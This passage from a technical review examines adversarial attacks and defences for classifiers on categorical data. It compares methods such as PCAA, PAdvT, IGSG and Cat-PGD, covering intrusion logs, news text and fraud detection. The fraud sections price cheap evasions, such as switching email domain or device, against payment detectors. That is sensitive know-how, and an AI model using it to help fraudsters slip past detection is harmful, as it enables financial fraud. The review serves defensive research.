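| | greedy | 66.1; 35 | 71.3; 38 | 79.4; 40 | 85.3; 42 | 91.1; 43 |
| | gradient, exhaustive | 41.5; 2.1 | 75.4; 1,022 | – | – | – |
| | gradient, greedy | 41.5; 1.0 | 63.7; 2.0 | 70.8; 2.9 | 75.9; 3.7 | 82.4; 4.6 |
| | PCAA | 60.6; 6.6 | 77.5; 6.6 | 85.3; 6.8 | 91.7; 6.7 | 94.6; 6.5 |
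| News | exhaustive | 41.2; 15 | 67.4; 22 | 75.9; 356 | 83.1; 19,160 | – |
| | greedy | 41.2; 15 | 60.7; 15 | 66.3; 16 | 74.5; 16 | 86.7; 16 |
| | gradient, exhaustive | 32.4; 0.4 | 59.2; 3.2 | 67.8; 151 | 79.2; 7,551 | – |
| | gradient, greedy | 32.4; 0.4 | 41.3; 0.4 | 56.1; 0.5 | 67.5; 0.6 | 72.3; 0.9 |
| | PCAA | 47.3; 9.0 | 61.5; 8.9 | 70.8; 9.1 | 79.6; 9.1 | 87.4; 8.9 |
| Genes | exhaustive | 72.1; 0.9 | 75.8; 1.0 | 81.4; 1.4 | 85.2; 2.7 | 90.9; 8.3 |
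| | greedy | 72.1; 0.9 | 74.4; 0.9 | 78.2; 0.9 | 80.6; 0.9 | 83.7; 0.9 |
| | gradient, exhaustive | 61.7; 0.03 | 68.3; 0.08 | 72.8; 0.3 | 77.1; 0.9 | 82.5; 3.6 |
| | gradient, greedy | 61.7; 0.03 | 65.3; 0.03 | 70.3; 0.03 | 74.8; 0.04 | 80.5; 0.04 |
| | PCAA | 64.3; 1.6 | 71.8; 1.6 | 79.3; 1.7 | 82.8; 1.7 | 84.7; 1.4 |

Exhaustive search on the logs takes half a minute with a budget of 1 and half an hour with a budget of 2, because the second stage then has about 1.2 million combinations to try. A third change would multiply the work by 1,103 again, to 26 days per log. PCAA takes six or seven seconds at every budget.

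PCAA's advantage over greedy search depends on the number of category values. On the logs, which have over a thousand values, PCAA beat greedy search by 3.5 points at a budget of five and took less than a sixth of the time. On the news, it led by 0.7 points and took a little over half the time. On the gene sequences, which have five values, greedy search was faster at every budget and more successful at budgets of one and two, so there is little reason to use PCAA on features with that few values.

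Like FEAT, PCAA needs the classifier's gradients, while exhaustive and greedy search need only its outputs. He et al. also left out Yang et al.'s Gumbel Attack, though it is more obviously related to PCAA than the greedy attack proposed alongside it.

The first column shows how much the gradient misses. At a budget of 1, the greedy search and its gradient variant differ only in how they choose the feature, since both try all its values. Choosing by gradient lowered the success rate from 66.1 to 41.5 per cent on the logs, from 41.2 to 32.4 on the news and from 72.1 to 61.7 on the genes. So for roughly a quarter of all logs, a single substitution worked, but only in a feature that the gradient did not rank first.

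### Beating an exhaustive search

At a budget of 1, the exhaustive search can try every possible change, so no attack should be able to beat it. Yet in the table, PCAA fooled the news classifier on 47.3 per cent of items and the exhaustive search on 41.2 per cent. In the 2023 version, PCAA is also ahead on the intrusion logs, by 67.56 to 66.11 per cent.

The appendix of the paper suggests an answer. The exhaustive search looks for the greatest loss, and it keeps the one input that has it. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so with three or more labels the input with the greatest loss need not be one with a wrong label. Suppose two substitutions in a log give these probabilities:

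| Substitution | Correct label | Wrong label A | Wrong label B | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | still correct |
| second | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | wrong |

The exhaustive search picks the first and fails, although it has already evaluated the second. PCAA tests up to 100 draws for a changed label, so it succeeds if it draws the second, whether by luck or because its distribution favours it.

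This can only happen when the correct label's probability falls within a narrow range. The successful change must leave the correct label with a probability below a half, and the change with the greatest loss must leave it with an even lower probability that is still higher than any other label's. With three labels, both probabilities must therefore be between a third and a half. The explanation is plausible for the logs, where the gap is 1.45 points, or about 15 inputs out of 1,000. The six-point gap on the news is harder to explain this way, even though four labels widen the range to between a quarter and a half.

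The searches may also have run on different news items. Another possible cause is that the first stage ranks features by the "largest change" in loss. If a program counts large falls as well as rises, it can pick a feature in which no value helps the attack. In either case, the easy fix is to stop the exhaustive search at the first input the classifier mislabels, so that no other attack can beat it at a budget of 1.

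### One change to an intrusion log

The 66 per cent success rate is surprising, because in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* FSGS nearly always fooled the plain classifier with a single substitution. In Bao and colleagues' tests of FEAT, the 20 per cent of logs on which FSGS failed must have needed more than one substitution.

| Study | Logs that one substitution can flip |
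|---|---|
| *Attackability Characterization* (2020) | nearly 100% |
| Bao and colleagues (2022) | at most 80% |
| He and colleagues (2022) | about 66% |

The search can't explain the difference, because testing all single changes involves no randomness. The 2020 study maximised a wrong label's score, while He and colleagues maximised the loss, but the last table shows that this choice rarely matters. The success criterion would push the difference in the opposite direction, because the 2020 study required a probability of at least 0.5 for the wrong label, which is stricter than requiring a change of label.

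The remaining possible causes are the classifier and the test inputs. All three studies used LSTMs, but each could have trained its own. In the 2020 study, the plain, noisy and positive LSTMs could all be fooled with one change, apart from an occasional figure of 1.20. Because this held for such different classifiers, ordinary variation in the weights is an unlikely cause. The cause is more likely to be something that those three networks shared and the later ones lacked. One possible cause is that the 2020 study switched off dropout. Training with dropout discourages a network from relying on any single entry, and might well produce one that takes two or three changes to fool, though He and colleagues don't say how they trained theirs.

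The test logs could also differ. The 2020 study attacked 1,000 sequences. He et al. give the dataset's size as 242,467 instances, which is the number of devices the logs came from, and elsewhere as no more than 1,000. They may have used the same 1,000 logs or a different selection with more confident predictions. The 2020 study released its code, so running both classifiers on one set of logs could settle the question. Until then, success rates on "the intrusion data" from different papers aren't comparable, even at the same budget.

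### PAdvT: training on the drawn inputs

Probabilistic Adversarial Training, or PAdvT, puts PCAA inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\;\text{average of}\;\max_\pi\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\max\Big(0,\sum_i-\ln\pi_i^{x_i}-\zeta\Big)\Big].$$

For each batch, the program runs PCAA on every example in parallel, draws a few altered versions from each distribution with Gumbel-Softmax, and updates the classifier on those. After each batch it also adjusts $\lambda$, raising the penalty on changes when the average sum exceeds $\zeta$ and lowering it otherwise. Running in parallel is essential because PCAA takes about nine seconds per news item.

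The table gives error rates on AG's News in per cent. The undefended figures almost exactly match the success rates at a budget of four characters, so that was evidently the budget used here.

| Training | No attack | HotFlip | Exhaustive | Greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 8.7 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| HotFlip | 14.0 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| PAdvT | 14.6 | 45.4 | 50.7 | 44.7 | 49.5 |

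PAdvT beats HotFlip training by 14 to 16 points under every attack, with almost the same loss of accuracy on unaltered news. It also protects against attacks that weren't part of the training. But it lowers accuracy on unaltered news from 91.3 to 85.4 per cent, and altering four characters still defeats the classifier half the time. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' own experiments, HotFlip training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered news, so the two groups must have trained quite differently.

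In the film review data, the features are words, each with a list of synonyms, and ASCC is the strongest competing method. These are error rates for the recurrent network.

| Training | No attack | Genetic | Exhaustive | Gradient, exhaustive | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 15.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| HotFlip | 17.4 | 50.6 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| attacks in a ball | 32.5 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
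| ASCC | 17.8 | 20.1 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| PAdvT | 18.6 | 22.3 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 33.9 |

ASCC is slightly ahead of PAdvT in every column except the last, where they tie. He and colleagues point out that ASCC assumes similar words have similar embeddings and PAdvT doesn't, which would give PAdvT an advantage on data without pretrained embeddings. They tested ASCC only on the reviews, where the assumption mostly holds.

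PAdvT's large lead over HotFlip training may be overstated. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent network with HotFlip-style training misclassified 27.5 per cent of reviews under the genetic attack, compared with 50.6 per cent in the PAdvT experiments. Training in a ball around each embedding also gave better results in Dong and colleagues' experiments, with errors on 15.4 per cent of unaltered reviews rather than 32.5 per cent. ASCC performed about the same in both. If Dong and colleagues' figure for HotFlip is fair, PAdvT's lead under the genetic attack shrinks from 28 points to 5.

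The results for ASCC also bear on the doubt, raised in the section on text, about whether a better search over synonyms would defeat it. Its error rate rises from 20.1 per cent under the genetic attack to 34.7 per cent under the exhaustive one. Most of the protection remains, but the genetic attack makes the classifier look considerably safer than it is.

It isn't clear how precise these numbers are. He and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report PAdvT's error under the genetic attack as 22.32 ± 0.065. If the interval is in percentage points, it conflicts with the 26.01 in another of their tables for the same network. If it is a fraction, it means ±6.5 points, which is wider than any difference between ASCC and PAdvT.

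### The allowance and the synonyms

Raising $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the recurrent network's error from 37.5 to 26.3 per cent under the genetic attack and from 41.3 to 37.8 per cent under the exhaustive attack. It also raised the error on unaltered reviews from 16.1 to 18.4 per cent. He et al. chose 0.4 as a good balance between the two.

Taken literally, an allowance of 0.4 is tiny. If the cross-entropy summed over the words stays below 0.4, at least $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 per cent, of the draws are the original review, and the expected number of altered words is at most 0.4. Training on so few altered reviews would hardly produce the protection in the table. Perhaps the program averages the cross-entropy over the words instead, in which case a 200-word review could have dozens of changes. Anyone reproducing PAdvT would need to know whether the program sums or averages.

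He and colleagues tried two variations. In the first, they mixed unaltered reviews into the training, which lowered the ordinary error by 0.3 points and raised the error under the exhaustive attack by about as much. In the second, they replaced the training loss with that of TRADES, a defence developed for continuous inputs. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the original text and adds a penalty when the predictions for the original and the altered text differ. On the news, the error rate with TRADES was 13.9 per cent without an attack and 51.3 per cent under the exhaustive attack, compared with 14.6 and 50.7 per cent for PAdvT. The differences are small, but the results show that a defence designed for images can work on categories once PCAA supplies the altered inputs. Xu and colleagues stress this point most in the published version.

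The quality of the synonym lists limits how useful this training can be. In one of the paper's examples, the permitted replacements for "good" in a film review include "bad". A classifier trained against that list learns to ignore a word that is highly informative about the review's sentiment. Another example replaces "looks" with "expects", so that a film "expects great". He and colleagues present their altered reviews as keeping the original meaning, and many do ("awful" becomes "horrendous"), but some of the attack's successes come from sentences that no longer make sense.

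### IGSG: lowering sensitivity without attacks

A defender can also penalise the classifier for depending too much on any one feature, without running an attack. This is an old idea for images. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) added the size of the input gradient to the training loss, and found that this protected classifiers at least as well as adversarial training. Each batch took slightly more than twice as long, because training then needs the gradient of a gradient. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoided that calculation by comparing the loss at two nearby inputs, which made the method fast enough for ImageNet, a very large image collection. By contrast, PCAA needs several gradients per round and many rounds for every training example.

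A small gradient isn't enough for safety, however. The theoretical bounds in the 2019 paper also require that the slope of the loss doesn't change abruptly, and with categories the attacker makes large changes to the input. For the loss $\max(0,\,e-2)$ from the section on text, the slope at the original word is zero even though switching to the word at $e=3$ raises the loss by 1, so a penalty on that slope would have no effect.

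Zhou and colleagues adapt the idea to categories with a measure called Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient, or IGSG. The name refers to two established ways of making gradients more informative. An integrated gradient averages the slope along the straight line between two inputs and multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the line and 1 for the rest, so the average is $1/3$, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the true rise of 1. A smoothed gradient averages the slope over many slightly altered copies of an input, so that a single flat spot or corner has less effect.

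Zhou and colleagues use IGSG to assess a classifier's decision boundary and its sensitivity to each feature, both of which, by their analysis, strongly influence the risk from attacks. They then use the same measure as a penalty in training. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of 0.4 to 12.2 percentage points, with the largest gains on high-dimensional data, where generating attacks for training also takes the most computation. The smallest gains are too small to matter much in practice, so the main reasons to use IGSG are its gains on high-dimensional data and the computation it saves.

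The penalty doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it can't overfit to one the way the malware detector trained with fixed rounding did. It also doesn't use a list of permitted changes. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess what an attacker might do, but the penalty may make the classifier less sensitive to features that no attacker can change.

Later work on tabular data has shifted from counting changes to checking whether the changed record could exist. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of deep networks on tables, objects that attacks such as the 2020 one on intrusion logs handle categorical features but ignore the relationships between them. This objection applies particularly to PCAA, which draws each feature independently of the others. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack called CAA as a proposed benchmark for testing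 defences. CAA combines gradient steps with a search and can respect such relationships.

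## Fraud detection: pricing each change and learning robust embeddings

Most of the budgets so far counted altered features, which is a poor measure of what limits a fraudster. A budget of one feature lets him get a new payment card but not change both his email address and his device, although the card costs far more. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) put the price of a different type of card at $20, based on darknet markets. They estimate that an address at another email domain costs $0.20 and that another device type, which software can fake, costs $0.10, for a total of $0.30.

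Such a cheap change can be enough to evade detection. In an example from Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso's 2023 slides on this work, a detector flags a $267 Visa payment when the recipient's email address is at epfl.ch but lets it through when the address is at gmail.com.

Kireev and colleagues (2022) therefore limit what the attacker can spend. A limit on the size of the change suits fraud no better than it suits malware. It's hard to say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, and the fraudster has no reason to care. (Researchers already measured evasion by its cost around 2005. Most of them went over to mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial images.)

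Successful attacks also differ in value. An attacker who gains $g$ at cost $c$ makes a profit of $g-c$, so requiring a minimum profit in effect gives him a separate budget for each payment. If he wants at least $50 from every fraud, he can spend up to $217 on the $267 payment but only $10 on a $60 one. $10 is enough for a new address and a new device but not for a card.

### A price for every pair of values

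In their follow-up paper on universal robust embeddings, Kireev and colleagues (2023) let the cost of a change depend on both the old value and the new one. For each feature, they define a cost matrix $C$, where $C^{jk}$ is the cost of changing value $j$ to value $k$. The diagonal is zero because keeping the same value costs nothing, and impossible changes have infinite cost.

For example, by the 2023 estimates, a hotmail.com email address costs $0.12, while an earthlink.net address costs $50 because it comes with an internet subscription. The rr.com domain no longer accepts new users.

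| From | To hotmail.com | To earthlink.net | To rr.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotmail.com | 0 | 50 | ∞ |
| earthlink.net | 0.12 | 0 | ∞ |
| rr.com | 0.12 | 50 | 0 |

A detector can safely treat an rr.com address as a sign of a genuine payment, since a fraudster who doesn't have one can't get one at any price.

Let $b_i$ be the one-hot vector of feature $i$ before the attack and $\hat b_i$ the one after it. The total cost is a weighted $\ell_1$ distance, which means a sum of absolute differences with a weight on each:

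$$c(b,\hat b)=\sum_i\sum_k w_i^k\,\lvert b_i^k-\hat b_i^k\rvert .$$

For a payment with an earthlink.net address, the weights are the prices of switching from that domain, $(0.12,\,0,\,\infty)$. Switching to hotmail.com flips two indicators, the old one with weight 0 and the new one with weight 0.12, so the formula counts the $0.12 cost only once.

These weights are a row of the matrix, so the correct formula is $w_i=C_i^{\top}b_i$. The 2023 paper instead defines them as $w_i=C_ib_i$, which picks out a column, as multiplying by a one-hot vector did with the embedding table. For earthlink.net the column is $(50,\,0,\,50)$, the prices of getting an earthlink.net address. A defender who trained with those weights and a $10 budget would assume that the fraudster can't afford to switch to hotmail.com, and would leave the detector open to that switch, which actually costs 12 cents.

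The slip in the formula is harmless when prices are the same in both directions, as with travel between two cities. It matters for a feature that records whether an applicant's email address is free, because Kireev and colleagues (2023) set the price of switching from a paid address to a free one at $0.10 and the reverse at $10. The slip may not affect the code, since a program that stores old values in columns and new values in rows would get the right prices from the printed formula.

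### Buying the most for each dollar

To attack a detector, Kireev and colleagues (2022) treat every possible input as a point in a graph. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one feature, and the link between them carries the price of that change. The search, Universal Greedy, goes as follows:

1. Query the classifier on every neighbour of the current input that the budget allows.
2. For each one, divide the rise in the wrong label's score by the price of the change.
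3. Move to the neighbour with the highest result. Stop if the label flips; otherwise start again from there.

The search needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. But it favors the changes that lower the fraud probability most per dollar, which can waste a tight budget. Say a payment has a fraud probability of 0.80 and goes through below 0.50. A new address costs $0.20 and lowers the probability by 0.10, a new device costs $0.10 and lowers it by 0.04, and a new card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.35. The reductions per dollar are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0175. With exactly $20, the fraudster could buy the card and succeed, but the search spends $0.30 on the address and device first, leaving too little for the card.

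A beam search would avoid this. In the experiments it made no difference, probably because the budgets of $10 and $30 either rule out the card or leave plenty of change. On the IEEE-CIS data, a public collection of about 600,000 online payments, the search succeeded on 45.3 per cent of correctly classified payments with $10, whether it kept one candidate or 100. With $30 the rates were between 56.0 and 56.6 per cent. (Removing the budget altogether raised the rate for a single candidate to 68.2 per cent. This is odd, since all three changes together cost $20.30 and $30 already covers them.)

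Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso also ran an exact search for the cheapest successful attack. The median attack found by Universal Greedy cost no more than this minimum, and on average its attacks cost 1.8 times as much. A few cost over 100 times the minimum. With these three prices, that can only happen when an attack uses a new card where a new address or a new device would have been enough.

Fraudsters could alter nearly every payment in the test data to get it past an undefended TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, at an average profit of $125. That figure counts the whole transaction amount as the fraudster's gain.

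### Cat-PGD: gradient steps with a price limit

At 1 to 10 seconds per example, the graph search is too slow to use inside training. Kireev and colleagues (2023) replace it there with Cat-PGD, a version for categories of projected gradient descent, the standard image attack. It relaxes each one-hot vector to a list of weights $\tilde b_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such lists is the convex hull of the one-hot vectors. The cost limit stays in force, with $\varepsilon$ now in dollars:

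$$\tilde b_i^k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k\tilde b_i^k=1,\qquad \sum_i\sum_k w_i^k\,\lvert b_i^k-\tilde b_i^k\rvert\le\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying such weights by the embedding table gives a blend of embeddings, so these are the same mixtures that ASCC makes from synonyms, with a price limit in place of the entropy penalty. (Xu and colleagues' PAdvT also trains on relaxed categories, which it draws from a probability distribution.)

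For each training example, Cat-PGD does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and take a step along it. The result usually breaks both rules.
2. Replace each feature's weights with the nearest list that is non-negative and adds up to 1.
3. Replace the whole input with the nearest point that the budget covers.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds, then go back to step 1. Stop after 20 gradient steps.

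The alternation is necessary because each projection partly undoes the other. For example, suppose a feature has two values, an old card and a new one that costs $10, and the attacker has $5. The input starts at $(1,\,0)$, and a gradient step might take it to $(0.6,\,1.0)$.

| Round | Weights that add up to 1 | After the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.50) |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.40, 0.50) |
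| 3 | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.50) |

The gap halves in every round, and after 20 rounds the weights are within a millionth of $(0.5,\,0.5)$. In general, plain alternation finds a point that obeys both rules, but not always the one nearest to where the gradient step landed. Dykstra's algorithm, which Cat-PGD uses, corrects for this by adding back, before each projection, what the same projection removed in the previous round. The correction makes no difference in this example.

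### Half a card

The mixture $(0.5,\,0.5)$ costs $10\times0.5=5$ dollars, which is within the budget, but it doesn't correspond to a real card. The new card costs 10 dollars, which is over the budget, so the only real input this attacker can afford is the original one.

For training, the error is at least conservative. Every real input within the budget also lies in the relaxed set, so a detector that resisted the whole set would resist every real attack within the budget. Cat-PGD doesn't prove such resistance, since its 20 gradient steps may miss the worst point. Training on the relaxed set also lowers accuracy, because the detector learns to rely less on card type, even though the fraudster can't change it.

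Kireev and colleagues (2023) describe their set as the tightest convex relaxation, which is true only of the one-hot vectors without a budget. With $5 to spend, the tightest convex set around the affordable inputs is the single point $(1,\,0)$. A defender could get much closer to that by deleting, before training, every value that costs more than the budget. Mixtures would then be a problem only when an attacker can afford each of several changes but not all of them together. Deletion would also remove the impossible values. The 2023 experiments give these a cost of $10,000 instead of infinity to avoid numerical problems, so with a budget of $100, an email domain that nobody can join can still get a weight of 1 per cent.

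The relaxation in the 2022 paper was even looser. It priced every switch within a feature at that feature's cheapest price and didn't require the weights to add up to 1. For example, if the cheapest switch is to hotmail.com at 12 cents, a switch to earthlink.net is also priced at 12 cents. Cat-PGD gave better accuracy with and without attacks, at every budget and on all three data sets in the comparison.

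Mixtures shouldn't be used to measure attacks. A half-and-half mix of two cards that fools the detector isn't a real payment, and rounding it gives either the original card or one the fraudster can't afford. Kireev and colleagues (2023) train with Cat-PGD but test with the graph search, which visits only real inputs.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an attack's results can be when it ignores the one-hot encoding. Its gradient attack on the IEEE-CIS data could move every number in the encoded input by 0.1. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.433 to 0.075, but none of the altered payments was valid. Many had a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. When the attack also restored a one-hot vector after each step by keeping the largest entry, it produced about 94 valid payments with a changed label.

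However, none of those 94 can have involved a switch of card brand, so the successes must have come from changes to other columns. An indicator that may move by only 0.1 goes from 1 to 0.9 or from 0 to 0.1, so the largest entry is always the original one. The malware detectors had the same rounding problem. A budget in dollars would allow some complete switches and forbid others, but Zeng and colleagues leave monetary budgets to future work.

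### Training only the embedding table

Many fraud teams use boosted trees or random forests, which often beat neural networks on tabular data. Trees have no gradients for adversarial training, but they can take embeddings as input. Kireev and colleagues (2023) therefore train a neural network, keep only its embedding table $Q$, and use those embeddings as input to the trees.

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't suit this plan. It rewards the whole network for resisting attacks, and the later layers can do much of the work, for instance by damping a difference between two email domains that is still present in the table. The trees never receive those layers. So the training splits the network in two and alternates between the parts:

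1. Hold the table fixed and train the other weights $\theta$ on unaltered data, in the ordinary way.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed, attack the training examples with Cat-PGD, and adjust only the table to lower the loss on the attacked versions.

Written as one problem, this is

$$\min_Q\ \text{average of}\ \max_{\tilde b}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(Q)}(Q\tilde b),\,y\big),\qquad \theta^*(Q)=\arg\min_\theta\ \text{average of}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(Qb),\,y\big).$$

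Training does not make the later layers robust to attacks, so all the robustness has to come from the embedding table. The table can provide it by moving the embeddings of two values closer together when an attacker can cheaply swap one for the other.

The embeddings come from the first layer because it keeps nearly all the information in the original categories. On IEEE-CIS, a random forest scored 83.6 per cent with the plain data, 83.0 with first-layer embeddings from a normally trained network, and 78.8 with last-layer embeddings.

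### Merging for the trees

Moving two embeddings close together protects a neural network, whose output changes gradually, but does little for a decision tree. If gmail.com is at 0.50 on some coordinate and hotmail.com is at 0.51, a tree can split at 0.505 and produce arbitrarily different outputs for the two domains.

The merging step addresses this by making close embeddings identical. It measures the distance between every pair of embeddings in a feature and sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the pairs lies below it. It then groups the values so that no two in a group are further apart than the threshold, and gives each group its average embedding. Both domains in the example end up at 0.505, so swapping them can't change the output of any classifier trained on the merged table, whatever search the attacker uses. A similar defence for the text classifiers turned all linked synonyms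 into one word, but its groups came from a thesaurus instead of robust training.

An experiment on bank account applications shows that the trees need both steps. The classifier consists of boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first without and then with an attack.

| Share of pairs below the threshold | Table trained alone | Ordinary adversarial training | Random embeddings |
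|---|---|---|---|
| no merging | 74.9; 48.3 | 74.3; 48.3 | 74.5; 49.1 |
| 0.05 | 74.1; 51.9 | 72.4; 51.0 | 71.7; 44.7 |
| 0.10 | 71.9; 61.4 | 71.8; 55.1 | 71.7; 44.7 |
| 0.15 | 71.6; 70.9 | 70.8; 53.3 | 71.7; 44.7 |
| 0.20 | 68.1; 67.7 | 70.8; 53.4 | 68.8; 47.3 |

Without merging, the robust embeddings are no better than random ones, and merging random embeddings only loses information. The best setting is 0.15, but the main results for stumps on these data match the row for 0.20, so they understate the method's best performance by about three points.

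### Accuracy and training time

Kireev and colleagues (2023) tested the method on IEEE-CIS, Bank Account Fraud (BAF, a million credit applications) and Credit (about 20 million simulated card payments). They sorted numerical columns into 10 bins to make every feature categorical. The attacker had a budget of $10 on IEEE-CIS, $1 on BAF and $100 on Credit, enough for most of the possible changes. LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for boosted trees. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, then under attack.

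| Data | Classifier | Ordinary input | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | random forest | 83.6; 48.0 | 81.0; 81.0 |
| | LightGBM | 81.2; 53.9 | 79.3; 78.5 |
| | boosted stumps | 66.9; 44.7 | 66.3; 66.3 |
| | CatBoost | 76.5; 51.1 | 76.1; 72.0 |
| BAF | random forest | 72.3; 42.8 | 65.8; 65.8 |
| | LightGBM | 74.1; 49.2 | 68.1; 67.5 |
| | boosted stumps | 74.1; 46.8 | 68.1; 67.7 |
| | CatBoost | 74.4; 48.2 | 67.2; 67.2 |
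| Credit | random forest | 78.0; 55.2 | 73.4; 66.7 |
| | LightGBM | 83.1; 69.9 | 79.6; 72.5 |
| | boosted stumps | 82.1; 70.9 | 80.6; 71.4 |
| | CatBoost | 83.3; 71.7 | 79.7; 71.9 |

An accuracy of about 50 per cent under attack can mean that the classifier misses most fraud. Genuine cases were randomly removed from these experiments so that half of the remaining cases are fraudulent, and the attacker alters only the fraudulent ones. If the ordinary random forest on IEEE-CIS classifies fraudulent and genuine cases equally well, correctly identified fraud accounts for 41.8 points of its 83.6 per cent accuracy. The attack lowers accuracy by 35.6 points, so the model misses about 85 per cent of the fraud it used to catch.

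On IEEE-CIS, the defence reduces performance on ordinary payments only slightly. The forest loses 2.6 points, and the attack then has no effect. On BAF, the loss is between six and seven points. On Credit, the defence is hardly worthwhile except for the forest, since CatBoost loses 3.6 points and gains only 0.2 under attack.

The 2023 comparison lacks a simple baseline. In 2022, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso compared their defences with a model that never sees the features a fraudster can change, so changing them can't fool it. This baseline lost only 0.2 points on a set of Twitter bots, which left little room for a more complex defence to do better. It lost 7 points on IEEE-CIS and over 12 on home loans. A natural equivalent for the 2023 tree models would be to group by hand all the domains and devices that cost less than the budget, then train as usual. Without that result, it's hard to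 say how much of the protection comes from the learned embedding table and how much from discarding the distinctions between cheap values.

The competing method in *On Lp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (2020), which trains stumps directly to withstand changes within a distance limit, did far worse. Its stumps scored 52.4 per cent on IEEE-CIS without an attack and 11.1 per cent with one. It was also slower to train (the table gives times in minutes).

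| Step | IEEE-CIS | BAF | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning the robust embeddings | 9.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| training stumps on them | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| training robust stumps directly | 233 | 5.0 | 175 |

Training TabNet itself with Cat-PGD raised its accuracy on IEEE-CIS under attack from 40.1 to 72.6 per cent, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 79.0 to 74.9 per cent. Its accuracy under attack falls steeply as the attacker's budget rises to $1, stays roughly level, and falls again at larger budgets. Prices explain most of this pattern. A new device and a hotmail.com address cost 22 cents together, so $1 covers nearly all the cheap changes. The next big purchases are a card for $20 or $25 and an earthlink.net address for $50.

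In the flat range, a real fraudster gains almost nothing from extra money, although Cat-PGD can already mix in half of a $20 card with a $10 budget. Large budgets also made training unstable. With a $100 budget, accuracy under attack rose to 61.2 per cent after 15 passes through the data but fell to 52.1 per cent after 30, so Kireev and colleagues (2023) stopped training early.

All of these accuracies under attack come from tests with Universal Greedy. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that any new defence for tabular data should at least be tested against their stronger attack, which combines gradients with search. Such a test matters less than usual for the merged trees, because no search can exploit a swap between two values with the same embedding, but TabNet lacks this protection.

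### Who sets the prices

The defender sets the price of each change, mostly by guessing. Kireev and colleagues (2023) took the price of a hotmail.com address from an online shop. They set a fake payslip at $10, a change of address at $1, and shopping in another city at 10 cents per kilometre. They present these numbers as a demonstration, since prices fluctuate.

The model also counts costs separately for each payment. In practice, a fraudster who has bought 50 stolen cards can switch between them at no extra cost and use one new email address for many payments, so the real cost per payment may be far lower than the purchase price of a card or email address.

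The 2022 paper's answer to this worry is that the defender needs only a lower bound on each price. A detector that resists everything an attacker could afford at low prices also resists an attacker who faces higher ones, because higher prices only remove options. The argument is sound, but the lower the assumed prices, the more changes the detector has to resist. If changing a feature is assumed to be free, the defender might as well drop that feature. The bound also has to hold for every change, since overestimating even one price can leave out changes the attacker can afford.

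Halving all prices has the same effect as doubling the budget, so experiments with a wrong budget also show what happens when all prices are wrong by the same factor. Kireev and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker with a large budget can still make high profits against a detector trained for a much smaller one. Assuming the wrong aim for the attacker can be worse than doing no adversarial training. On the home loans, training against a fixed budget of $4,000 sometimes raised the profit of an attacker who spends more on bigger loans. Training against an attacker who seeks a minimum profit helped against both kinds of attacker, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the aim is unknown.

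Errors in the relative prices are harder to judge. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study linear classifiers whose users, such as loan applicants, change their own data to get accepted. They prove that if the assumed costs of these changes differ at all from the true costs, a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true ones for some population. They propose training against the worst case over a set of plausible costs.

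This doesn't contradict the lower-bound argument, because the two settings differ. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, honest applicants also adjust their data, and a strict classifier may rely on their doing so. If the change costs more than the designer assumed, honest people stop making it and get rejected. A genuine customer doesn't buy a new email address to please a fraud detector, so overestimating the fraudster's options lowers accuracy in training but doesn't cause these unexpected rejections later. The theorem also concerns a worst-case population. In an experiment from *Strategic Classification* (2015), a classifier designed around a cost function with the wrong coefficients and a missing term still beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when there was little gaming.

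Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, tested how much the effort scores assigned to changes matter, using 11,055 websites. They based the scores on time, with one unit for a change a phisher can make within a day, such as tidying up a link, and four units for weeks of work, such as building up traffic. They then used an exact search to find the least effort needed to evade each detector. The median was two units for logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, although their accuracies ranged from 92.7 to 96.5 per cent. Random errors of up to 20 per cent in every score left the median for boosted trees at two, while doubling the scores of the easy changes doubled that median.

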